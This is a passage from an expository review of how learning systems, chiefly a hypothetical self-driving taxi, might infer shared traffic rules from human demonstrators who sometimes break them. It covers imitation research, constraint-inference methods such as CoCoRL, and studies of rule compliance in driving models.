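Later experiments cast doubt on this reading. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, obtained the original result and then made one change. The adult put on the blanket before a five-minute warm-up, so the infants had time to get used to it. Her hands were still occupied, but now most infants copied the head touch:

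| Experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71% | 29%, or 73% once the blanket was familiar |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

Beisert and colleagues concluded that the odd-looking blanket distracted the infants from what the adult did with her head. Paulus and colleagues had proposed in 2011 that posture matters, because infants put their hands on the table to lean forward and find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. Buttelmann and Zmyj replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) that the posture results have other explanations.

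Heimann and colleagues tested 63 infants and found no difference between the two conditions. Unlike experimenters in some earlier studies, theirs didn't shiver or say they were cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less obvious. Whether infants reason about an adult's constraints remains unsettled.

Older children often copy actions that clearly have no effect. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), a person used a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box and included some needless steps. When the box was transparent, making it visible that these steps had no effect, chimpanzees left them out, but children aged three and four still copied them.

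Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children misunderstand needless steps and automatically treat them as necessary. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) gives a reason to doubt this. In that study, 62% of the children copied a needless action at least once, even though the objects were familiar. Those who copied an action later rated it as sillier than the other children did, so they apparently knew it was pointless.

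The people in these experiments were mostly performing for the child. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) studied something closer to learning from a bystander. They disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and a researcher posing as a visitor opened it while real visitors approached. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied every needless step, although nobody had taught them how to use it or asked them to copy.

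One explanation is that people treat needless steps as customs. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (2020) cites an experiment in which children making a necklace touched each bead to their foreheads only if an adult had said that everyone always did this there. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023), infants watched a character copy the routes of an efficient and an inefficient agent. The infants then expected the character to approach the inefficient agent, perhaps because they took the shared detour as a sign of a social bond.

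Stopping at an empty junction is also needless if the only aim is to get across. A taxi that skipped every action with no visible use, as the chimpanzees did, would skip the stop. Copying needless actions wastes time, but it can preserve rules whose purpose the learner doesn't understand.

### Averaging over like-minded drivers

A machine learner could also copy a whole crowd, provided that its members want roughly the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher's reward weights are a noisy copy of one underlying set:

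$$w_i = w^\star + \eta_i$$

Here $w^\star$ is the underlying weights and $\eta_i$ is teacher $i$'s random deviation from them. Each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. The learner should perform well under $w^\star$, which it never sees.

Their benchmark is a policy that picks one teacher at random for each journey and copies that teacher throughout. Because rewards are weighted sums of features, any policy with the same feature totals as the crowd earns about as much as this benchmark. The learner comes within $\epsilon$ points of it, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of teachers is at least

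$$n \ge \frac{72\, d\, \ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, about 80,000 drivers are enough for an error of at most one point, on a scale where a journey can earn up to about 17. The learner has to watch each driver for 38 steps. Fewer drivers may do in practice, but numbers like these suit bystander data better than lessons from hired teachers.

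The random pick comes close to the best policy when the teachers deviate little from $w^\star$. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can beat it, even with infinitely many teachers. Their proof uses a situation like a choice between three routes. One route is balanced, and each of the others is very good in one respect and slightly bad in another. The balanced route is best by the underlying weights, but the noise leads exactly a third of the teachers to choose each route. A different set of underlying weights, under which another route is best, produces the same split, so the learner can't tell from the teachers' choices which route to take.

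Averaging over many teachers doesn't remove an error they all share. If most drivers in a city put too little weight on stopping, a self-driving taxi that matches their average behavior will too.

*Learning From Diverse Experts* (2025) allows for real differences in preference. The method infers each expert's reward, which has several components such as speed and comfort, and penalises disagreement between experts about those components. The learner can then adopt a mix of preferences that no expert had. Another network estimates the preferences behind recordings without preference labels. The method approached expert performance when every recording was labelled, and stayed competitive when labels were few or noisy.

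### Estimating who is skilled

Even drivers with the same aim differ in ability. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method that needs to know who made each recording but not how good that person is. It assumes that there is one ideal policy $\pi^*$ and that demonstrators depart from it at random:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

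Demonstrator $i$ has expertise $\rho_i(s)$ between 0 and 1 in situation $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. An expertise of 1 gives the ideal policy, and an expertise near 0 gives random choices. Training fits the ideal policy and all the expertise scores together to predict the recorded actions as well as possible. Because the scores depend on the situation, the learner can follow one driver at roundabouts and another on the motorway.

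The method outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In a simulated obstacle course where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cloning. On about 10 million online chess games, it correctly ranked five groups of players by strength without access to their ratings.

In a task where a robot arm puts a square nut on a rod, the method did worse when weaker demonstrators were excluded. It succeeded in 72.7% of trials when trained only on the two best operators and in 78% when trained on all six, although the larger set also had three times as many recordings. Ordinary cloning with a memory of past steps did as well as the method on the full set, but worse than it on each of the smaller sets.

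This model defines expertise as agreement with a single ideal policy, which causes trouble at the stop sign. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers roll through 95% of the time, and the other 30 stop 95% of the time. An ordinary clone would roll through in 68% of cases. If stopping were the ideal policy, the model could predict rolling through at most half the time, even for the least expert driver, which doesn't fit the 70. The best fit makes rolling through the ideal, rates the 70 as experts and treats the 30 who obey the law as acting at random. The taxi would then roll through at least 95% of the time. Estimating expertise makes the taxi's conduct worse than the clone's because the model cannot represent a violation that people commit reliably.

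Other methods also need demonstrators to agree on what they are doing. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey have a robot consider actions close to the recorded ones and look for a simple policy that the person may have meant to show, without scoring people. This helped a robot arm learn air hockey from people who sometimes missed the puck, but the method suits cases where all the teachers are trying to teach the same task.

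Ortmann, Dutt and Luhmann (2024), in *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an observer that learns about the demonstrator as well as the task. It estimates how quickly the demonstrator learns and how consistently they choose, and uses these estimates to infer what they believed at each point. Such an observer could recognise a novice's early mistakes as mistakes. But the simulated task was only a repeated choice between two options, and the observer saw most of the rewards, whereas a taxi can't see the rewards other drivers receive.

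### Learning when to follow others

The learners described so far are designed to imitate. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a learner that only pursues its own reward would discover on its own that watching others helps. In their main game, agents visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. An agent earns a point for the first tile it visits, whichever it is, and for each later tile in the right order. It loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. Experts play in the same grid but have no reason to help.

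Ordinary reinforcement learners ignored the experts. They went to one tile, took the guaranteed point and stopped. This happened because the training rule multiplies each update by the reward that followed. If a learner sees an expert do something useful but gets no reward in that round, the update is zero.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novices to predict what they would see next. Wrong predictions change the network even when there is no reward, and good predictions depend partly on anticipating what the experts will do. With this addition, most of the novices outperformed the experts. They waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for any mistakes, then followed. They could also use new experts to navigate a maze they had never seen.

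This worked only under favourable conditions. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, the novices didn't learn to rely on others. When the experts were imperfect, only one novice in five surpassed them. Novices that always trained with experts stopped exploring once the experts were gone, though mixing solo and shared practice fixed this. All agents had the same reward function, and Ndousse and colleagues left the study of experts with different goals to future work.

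The experts also changed colour as they earned points, so success was visible. Cars show no comparable sign of success. The closest thing a taxi could observe is how quickly a driver gets through the junction, and a taxi that chose whom to copy on that basis would favour drivers who don't stop.

### Demonstrators who know that a machine is learning from them

People in the showing-versus-doing experiment became more informative when they knew someone would learn from them, because they gained from the observer's success. People whose interests conflict with the learner's may become less informative. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people and acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants the robot to favour their own wishes, so each has a reason to exaggerate them.

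Suppose three drivers know that the taxi will copy their average waiting time at the junction. Two of them wait for 2 seconds. The third wants the taxi to wait for 5 seconds, and can achieve this by waiting for 3 × 5 − 2 − 2 = 11 seconds. Matching feature totals works well for like-minded teachers, but it is open to this kind of manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can find the best exaggeration quickly.

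Changing the learning method doesn't solve the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a method under which nobody ever gains by misrepresenting their wishes must restrict the outcome to two possibilities, let one person decide, or choose at random between methods of these two kinds.

The theorem applies when people care only about what the robot does afterwards. A real demonstration also affects the person who gives it, and the driver who waits for 11 seconds gets to work later. Fickinger and colleagues write the demonstrator's aim as

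$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\, R_i(\text{robot's behaviour})$$

where $R_i(\tau_i)$ is what person $i$ gets from their own demonstration, and $\beta$ is how much this matters compared with the robot's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$, honesty is always a best choice once $\beta$ exceeds $M$. Smaller values help too. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote tactically falls from a third to a ninth when $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1.

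Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when $\beta$ is close to zero. It learned from Twitter users in 2016, and pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences for the writer.

One advantage of learning from bystanders is that they usually have little reason to mislead the learner. Most drivers, for example, care far more about their own journey than about what a taxi might learn from it. A delivery company probably has more reason to mislead, if having a few of its vans drive oddly for a week could change how a whole fleet of taxis treats them.

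### Skilled, like-minded and badly behaved

An honest demonstrator can still be a bad example. Suppose a courier passes the junction twenty times a day, is in as much of a hurry as the taxi's passenger and has never had a crash, but rolls through the stop sign. A learner driver with an instructor stops every time, but misjudges gaps and is going somewhere else. A taxi that chooses whom to copy by how similar their goals are, by skill or by both will copy the courier and learn to roll through the stop sign.

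This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who knows the junction well can tell when skipping the stop is safe, so breaking the rule is less risky for them, and someone in a hurry gains more from breaking it. The gem game couldn't reveal the problem because it had no forbidden gems, so a participant who found the aligned agent had found a good model to copy in every respect that mattered.

Choosing whom to copy by their good character may be difficult. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally, and preferred the prosocial model only when they knew that the task had more than one solution. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (2020) lists several failed attempts to replicate infants' preference for helpful characters. A self-driving taxi that has only seen drivers roll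 through stop signs is in a similar position to a child who knows only one solution.

The taxi could copy the courier when judging gaps and the learner driver when obeying signs. But to choose the learner driver for signs, it must already know that stopping is right, and then it hardly needs anyone to copy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers shared constraints and individual preferences together from experts who pursue different objectives, without picking one of them to copy for the rules.

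## Can shared rules be inferred from people with different goals?

The taxi learns little from one commuter who never drives in the bus lane, because the lane may not lead where the commuter is going. But if hundreds of drivers with different destinations all queue beside an empty bus lane that would save each of them two minutes, the most likely explanation is a rule that they all follow.

Researchers call this kind of inference inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The learner plans the best route to the demonstrator's goal. If that route crosses an area the demonstrator avoided, the learner marks the area as forbidden and plans again, until its route matches the demonstrator's. These methods usually assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's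 reward function, but a taxi watching strangers doesn't know their reward functions.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning), a method that infers safety constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards.

### Limits instead of penalties

CoCoRL describes the drivers' situation as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and limits to the usual states, actions and rewards. Each driver tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping every cost within its limit:

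$$\max_\pi\; G_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi_j \ \text{ for every rule } j$$

$G_r(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward of policy $\pi$. The cost $c_j$ might be 1 for each second above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. $J_j$ is then the expected discounted number of such seconds, and $\xi_j$ is the most the rule allows. The drivers have different rewards but share the same costs and limits, which the learner doesn't know.

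A simpler approach would be to infer a reward for each driver and split it into a personal part and a penalty that all drivers share. Lindner and colleagues proved that this can be impossible, even if the learner knows the personal parts. Their proof uses a single choice between two actions, like a driver's choice between two side streets. Suppose a town lets each driver use each street for at most half of their trips, so the only lawful policy is to split the trips equally. One driver likes both streets equally, so a penalty can explain the equal split only if it is the same on both streets. Another driver gets one more point from the second street, so the penalty there would have to be one point higher, which means no single penalty fits both drivers.

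Even with one driver, a penalty isn't enough. If it makes both streets equally attractive, always using the same street is also a best policy, even though it breaks the rule.

### Combining the conduct of safe drivers

CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of features, so a driver's costs depend only on the driver's feature totals. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin before each journey and then drives like driver 1 or driver 2 throughout. Its expected totals are the average of theirs, and so are its costs. If both drivers stay within a limit, their average does too. The same holds for any other odds $\lambda$:

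$$J_j(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \lambda J_j(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) J_j(\pi_2) \le \xi_j$$

The set of safe policies is therefore convex, which means that a straight line between two safe points never leaves it. CoCoRL takes all mixtures of the $k$ drivers it has observed:

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\pi \;\Big|\; f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\ \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

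Here $f(\pi)$ stands for a policy's feature totals. On a chart with one axis per feature, this set is the convex hull of the drivers' points, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

For example, let the first feature be time above the speed limit and the second be time spent too close to the car in front. The true limit is 0.6 on each, but the taxi doesn't know this. It has observed three safe drivers with totals of (0.1, 0.6), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1). To find out whether it may drive in a way that gives (0.3, 0.3), it looks for a mixture with those totals:

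$$\tfrac{5}{16}(0.1,\,0.6) + \tfrac{7}{16}(0.5,\,0.2) + \tfrac{4}{16}(0.2,\,0.1) = (0.3,\,0.3)$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the point lies in the hull and the taxi can conclude that this way of driving is safe.

Lindner and colleagues proved that if all the demonstrators are safe, every policy in the hull is safe too. The drivers may have any goals and may drive badly in other respects, and the learner doesn't need to know how many rules there are. The learner can turn the edges of the hull into ordinary limits and then find the best policy within them for a new passenger.

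The hull is also the largest set of policies that the learner can safely assume are allowed. For any policy outside it, some set of rules would fit the same drivers and forbid that policy. This makes CoCoRL very cautious. A taxi with totals of (0.5, 0.5) would respect both limits, but its point lies outside the hull. So does (0, 0), a taxi that never speeds or follows too closely. The learner can't assume even this taxi is allowed, because it can't infer from the data that less of either behavior is always allowed.

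If the drivers also chose optimally, the learner can use a geometric version of the bus lane argument to identify some policies as certainly unsafe. Suppose a policy lies beyond one driver's point, as seen from the other drivers' points. Any goal that made this driver's choice the best would make that policy at least as good, and usually better. The driver didn't choose it, so a rule must forbid it.

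With enough drivers, the hull grows until it contains everything the learner needs. If each driver is optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and new passengers' wishes follow the same distribution as the drivers', then the probability of losing any reward through excessive caution is at most $\delta$ once

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

where $N$ is the number of corners of the true safe set. If the safe set in the example is a square with four corners, about 350 drivers are enough for 95% confidence. Lindner and colleagues also proved convergence for drivers who follow a softmax model within the limits. With two features, a steadiness of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that formula asks for about two billion drivers, so it says little about how many a real system would need.

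Both results assume that the learner knows each driver's totals exactly. In practice it has to estimate them, and to halve the estimation error it needs four times as many journeys from each driver. A taxi that observes a driver only once would need a further assumption, such as that each individual journey was safe.

### Tests on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 100 random grids of 10 by 10 cells, each with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only to a limited extent. CoCoRL returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations were added. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards, all produced unsafe policies.

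The second test was a simulated four-way junction. The researchers compared CoCoRL with inferred penalties and with an idealised imitator, which copied every demonstrator perfectly and picked the best one for each new goal:

| Test at the junction | CoCoRL | Inferred penalties | Idealised imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goals and traffic as in training | Safe | Fairly good reward, often unsafe | Better reward than CoCoRL |
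| Trained on left and right turns, tested on going straight | Safe | More violations than before | Much worse reward than CoCoRL |
| Trained in cautious traffic, tested in aggressive traffic | Safe | Often unsafe | Unsafe |

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stood still before the junction. The cars with inferred penalties usually avoided crashes, which also lowered their reward, but they broke speed limits and did not keep safe distances.

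These results are encouraging for the taxi, because the learner drove straight ahead after seeing only turns. But the researchers had specified that the rules concerned only speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. If the features had included the direction of travel, a hull built from left and right turns would have excluded going straight. "Safe" was also defined loosely, with limits that allowed speeding in up to 20% of time steps and collisions in up to 5%.

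### When the learner knows the goals

CoCoRL treats everything outside the hull as forbidden, whether or not anyone had a reason to do it. A learner that knows the drivers' goals can be more selective. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for behaviour that would have earned an expert more reward but that the expert avoided. They set this up as a game between a learner that chooses a policy and an opponent that chooses a constraint:

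$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)$$

$J(\pi, r-\lambda c)$ is the total reward of a policy after a penalty for violating constraint $c$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The game runs in rounds:

1. The learner finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. At first it might drive down the bus lane.
2. The opponent looks for a constraint that the learner's policies so far violate much more than the expert does. Here it would choose a ban on the bus lane.
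3. The learner plans again under the new constraint, and the opponent looks for the next difference.

With enough rounds, the game produces a constraint under which the learner earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule only slightly more than the expert does. This holds even if the expert isn't optimal. The weight $\lambda$ can differ between tasks, so a driver who gains more from the bus lane faces a heavier penalty. Kim and colleagues point out that the proof against a single shared penalty therefore doesn't apply to their method.

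With only one task, the opponent can do well by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. If the only expert turns left, a ban on the road to the right distinguishes the expert from a learner that sometimes tries that road. Adding an expert who turns right rules out that ban, because the constraint has to fit all the experts. A ban on the bus lane is still possible, since neither expert uses it.

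Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them didn't work either. When the learner used all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze and matched the experts' reward and safety.

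Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more data than learning to do well on average over similar tasks. In a grid with 100 cells and five actions, exact identification would take 500 distinct experts, all of them optimal and held back by the constraint. The number of tasks needed to do well on average grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only replay mixtures of what experts did, which may be far from optimal for a new task. The criticism is fair, but their own method needs every driver's reward function, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. If the taxi overestimates how much a driver values time, it may mistake a pause to admire the view for obedience to a rule.

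Shah and colleagues infer the preferences as well. Their method alternates between estimating which type of expert produced each record and estimating what each type prefers. It then marks an unvisited place as forbidden if that makes the combined records of all types more probable. In one grid, half of the 20 records came from agents that liked grass and half from agents that liked rocks, and none of the agents could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells that no agent had visited.

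On a smaller grid, the method's inferred constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Separating the two kinds of agent probably explains little of this gain, because in another comparison the full method had an error of 0.0233 and a version that assumed a single set of preferences had 0.0267. Both errors varied between runs by more than this difference.

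### What one rule-breaker does

All three methods need demonstrators who obey the rules. In the example with two features, suppose the taxi also observes a driver with totals of (0.9, 0.9), far above both limits. The taxi doesn't know that this driver is breaking the rules, so it adds the point to the hull. Now consider a policy halfway between the new driver and the second safe one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5,\,0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9,\,0.9) = (0.7,\,0.55)$$

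CoCoRL classifies this policy as safe, although its 0.7 for speeding exceeds the limit of 0.6. More than a third of the enlarged hull's area breaks at least one limit. A taxi whose passenger gains from both speeding and driving close would choose (0.9, 0.9), exactly copying the rule-breaker.

Observing a thousand more careful drivers wouldn't help, because new points can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. More data can make things worse. If one driver in a hundred is unsafe, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one unsafe driver. An ambulance on call would stretch the hull in the same way. The practical version of CoCoRL builds its hull by repeatedly adding the driver farthest from the current one, so it would tend to pick extreme rule-breakers early. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption that demonstrations are safe among the method's main limitations.

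The other two methods have a similar weakness, although neither project tested it:

| Method | Behaviour that nobody shows | Behaviour that one rule-breaker shows |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoRL | Forbidden if it falls outside the hull | Allowed, along with mixtures of it and safe behaviour |
| Kim and colleagues, with several tasks | Forbidden mainly if it would have paid off | Can rule out the true constraint, because the algorithm considers only constraints that every expert satisfies |
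| Shah and colleagues | Forbidden if this makes the records more probable | Allowed, because only places that no expert visited can become forbidden |

More drivers reduce the number of false rules in the middle column but make the errors in the last column more likely.

Recent papers often make the same assumption. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat all demonstrated behaviour as permitted. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also learns from experts who carry out their tasks safely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent a speed limit that an expert occasionally breaks.

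One earlier method does leave room for violations. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn constraints that have to hold only on average. Their learner knows the reward and collects a set $\Pi$ of policies that do well under the constraints it has tried so far. It then adjusts the cost function:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\, \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J_\pi(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\pi_E}(c) \le \beta$$

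This makes the collected policies as costly as possible while keeping the experts' average cost within a fixed limit $\beta$. An occasional violation by an expert no longer removes the constraint.

An average limit restricts only the learner's average behavior, so it can permit some violations. Suppose drivers roll through 20% of stop signs. The learner can scale the cost so that this rate just meets the limit, and the taxi may then roll through 20% of them too. The records are the same whether people break a ban 20% of the time or fully use a 20% allowance.

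### Inferring norms while expecting violations

Another approach keeps the rule strict but treats violations as noise. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, give the learner a list of possible norms. It assumes that everyone shares the same norms while pursuing their own interests, and that they comply with each norm at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the time. After each observed action, it updates its belief in norm $\nu$:

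$$P(\nu \mid s,a) \propto \pi(a \mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s,\nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

$Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone who follows their own interests but is penalized for breaking the norm. A violation has a low value, so it is unlikely under the norm but not impossible. If an agent passes up something it wants, that is evidence for a norm against taking it.

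The researchers tested this in a simulated world where agents harvest apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents strip an orchard or let the nearby river get polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's land and cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps and had to pick out the five norms from 68 candidates.

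It learned most of them within that time, while earlier methods without an explicit model of norms needed millions of steps. The exception was an obligation for farmers to pay the cleaners. Farmers had to chase a cleaner in order to pay, and often failed. The learner treated many of these failures as signs that the norm didn't exist, so its belief in the norm reached only about 0.4.

The learner also adopted many norms that nobody followed. The table shows its results over time, averaged over 13 runs and counting a norm as adopted once the learner was at least 95% sure of it:

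| Steps observed | 75 | 150 | 225 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted norms that were real | 47% | 43% | 34% | 32% |
| Real norms that the learner had adopted | 25% | 57% | 79% | 83% |

By the end, about two thirds of the norms the learner had inferred were false. It accepted some because they overlapped with real norms and it judged each norm separately. For example, behaviour that follows a rule about a river that is 30% dirty also supports a rule about one that is 40% dirty. Others arose by accident because the agents kept the river fairly clean. The learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty, so it concluded that moving was forbidden then.

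The false norms probably matter less for a taxi than for a robot with many possible duties, because most of these norms would only slow the taxi down. But they can spread. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started with three learners and no experienced agents, the learners watched one another and converged on shared norms, many of them pointless. A fleet of taxis that learned from other taxis could also converge on pointless norms.

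### When does a violation start to look like permission?

The experienced agents in these experiments were certain of all five norms, so the results don't show how many deliberate rule-breakers the method could tolerate. A simplified version of the same calculation gives an idea. Suppose the taxi assumes that a fraction $v$ of drivers would roll through the stop sign if stopping were a norm, and a larger fraction $u$ if it weren't. Each driver who stops raises the odds in favour of the norm, and each driver who rolls through lowers them. The two effects balance when the observed share of drivers rolling through is

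$$f^* = \frac{\ln\frac{1-v}{1-u}}{\ln\frac{1-v}{1-u} + \ln\frac{u}{v}}$$

Below this threshold, more observations make the taxi surer that the norm exists. Above it, they make the taxi surer that it doesn't.

| Expected to roll through if there is a norm | Expected to roll through if there isn't | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 31% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 64% |
| 70% | 95% | 85% |

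The threshold therefore depends on what the taxi assumes before it watches anyone. If 80% of drivers roll through, a taxi with one of the first three sets of assumptions infers that there is no norm, while a taxi with the last set infers that there is one, because it assumes that very few drivers would stop at an empty junction without a reason.

Near the threshold, a small change in behaviour can reverse the conclusion. Under the assumptions in the first row, a taxi that starts from even odds and sees 20 of 100 drivers roll through becomes practically certain that stopping is a norm. If 40 roll through, its belief in the norm falls to about one in ten billion, even though most drivers stopped. Neither assumed rate is 40%, but the calculation still assigns nearly all the probability to the closer one. A more careful learner would estimate the violation rate instead of assuming it. This would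 make it less overconfident, but it would still need some idea of how drivers behave where there is no norm.

Other people's reactions could supply some of the missing evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments, but they note that it is evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to follow it. If drivers usually roll through but stop whenever a police car is in sight, the taxi has good reason to believe the rule exists, even where most people break it.

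## Do driving systems pick up the rule-breaking of human drivers?

A driving system trained to imitate human drivers breaks rules about as often as the drivers in its training data do.

### Violations in the records

Speeding is the easiest violation to count. Official roadside surveys in Britain regularly find that more than four in ten cars exceed the limit on free-flowing 30 mph roads.

Tesla has published an indirect measure from Europe. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, covers 708 random samples in which FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic, so at least half of the vehicles around it were also exceeding that limit. All the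 samples come from moments when the Tesla was speeding, so they don't show how often people speed in general.

Rolling stops and short following gaps are also common, but their rates depend on how they are defined. A car that crosses the stop line at 3 km/h counts as stopped under a 5 km/h threshold but not under a 1 km/h threshold. When another car cuts in, the driver behind has a short gap for a few seconds without choosing to follow closely.

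Errors in the data can also create violations that nobody committed. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) inferred recorded cars' steering and acceleration from their changing positions. They rounded the results to a grid of 651 possible actions and replayed them in a simulator, where more than 12% of the cars left the road, though most of the real cars presumably hadn't. Similarly, a position error of half a metre could make a car appear to have crossed a stop line.

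### Copied violations and other failures

A driving model that learned from people may break a rule because the people did. It may also break the rule because it failed to recognise the sign or the situation, or because it saw too few examples to learn the right response, even if every driver in those examples obeyed.

Researchers could test whether copying is the cause by training the same model twice, once on all the records and once without the violations, and comparing the results. None of the three studies below did this using records of human drivers, but they help distinguish the possible causes.

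Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained a model by imitation and then corrected it with rules from the UK Highway Code:

1. They recorded about 20,000 images in the CARLA simulator, together with the driving commands. The demonstrator was a program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.
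2. A model that processes images and text learned to predict the program's commands.
3. A second such model described each scene in yes-or-no terms, such as whether the road was wet or a pedestrian was crossing.
4. The driving model proposed four actions for each scene. A simple model of the car's motion predicted the result of each, and a logic program checked it against the rules.
5. Reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring actions more likely.

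The score of an action $a$ was

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is how many the action satisfies, and $s_r$ is 1 for a satisfied rule and −1 for a broken one. The last term penalises departures from the demonstrator's action $a^*$. If one rule applies, obeying it earns 1.05 points and breaking it loses 1. Switching from full throttle to none loses only 1 point, so obeying the rule scores higher even when it means departing a long way from the demonstration.

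| Rule | Compliance after imitation | After rule-guided training (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Safe speed in other conditions | 98.4% to 100% | 100% |
| Safe following distance | 75% to 87%, depending on the situation | About 2 to 4 points higher |
| Giving way to pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| All rules together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

Following distance improved least, probably because it depends on what the car ahead does as well as on the model's own action.

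Dagda and colleagues conclude from the icy-road result that the demonstrations didn't always follow the rules. This is plausible, since the program that produced them apparently had no instruction to slow down for ice. In that case the model copied a violation from a program rather than a person. Constraint inference would also treat the program's speed on ice as allowed.

Copying may not explain all of the violations, though. The model's throttle commands differed from the demonstrator's by 47% on average after imitation, but by only 19% after the rule-guided stage. The model therefore moved closer to both the demonstrator and the rules, which suggests that some of the early violations came from poor imitation. Some of the roads labeled "icy" may also have been merely wet, because the training data covered clear and rainy weather and the second model classified roads as icy from the images.

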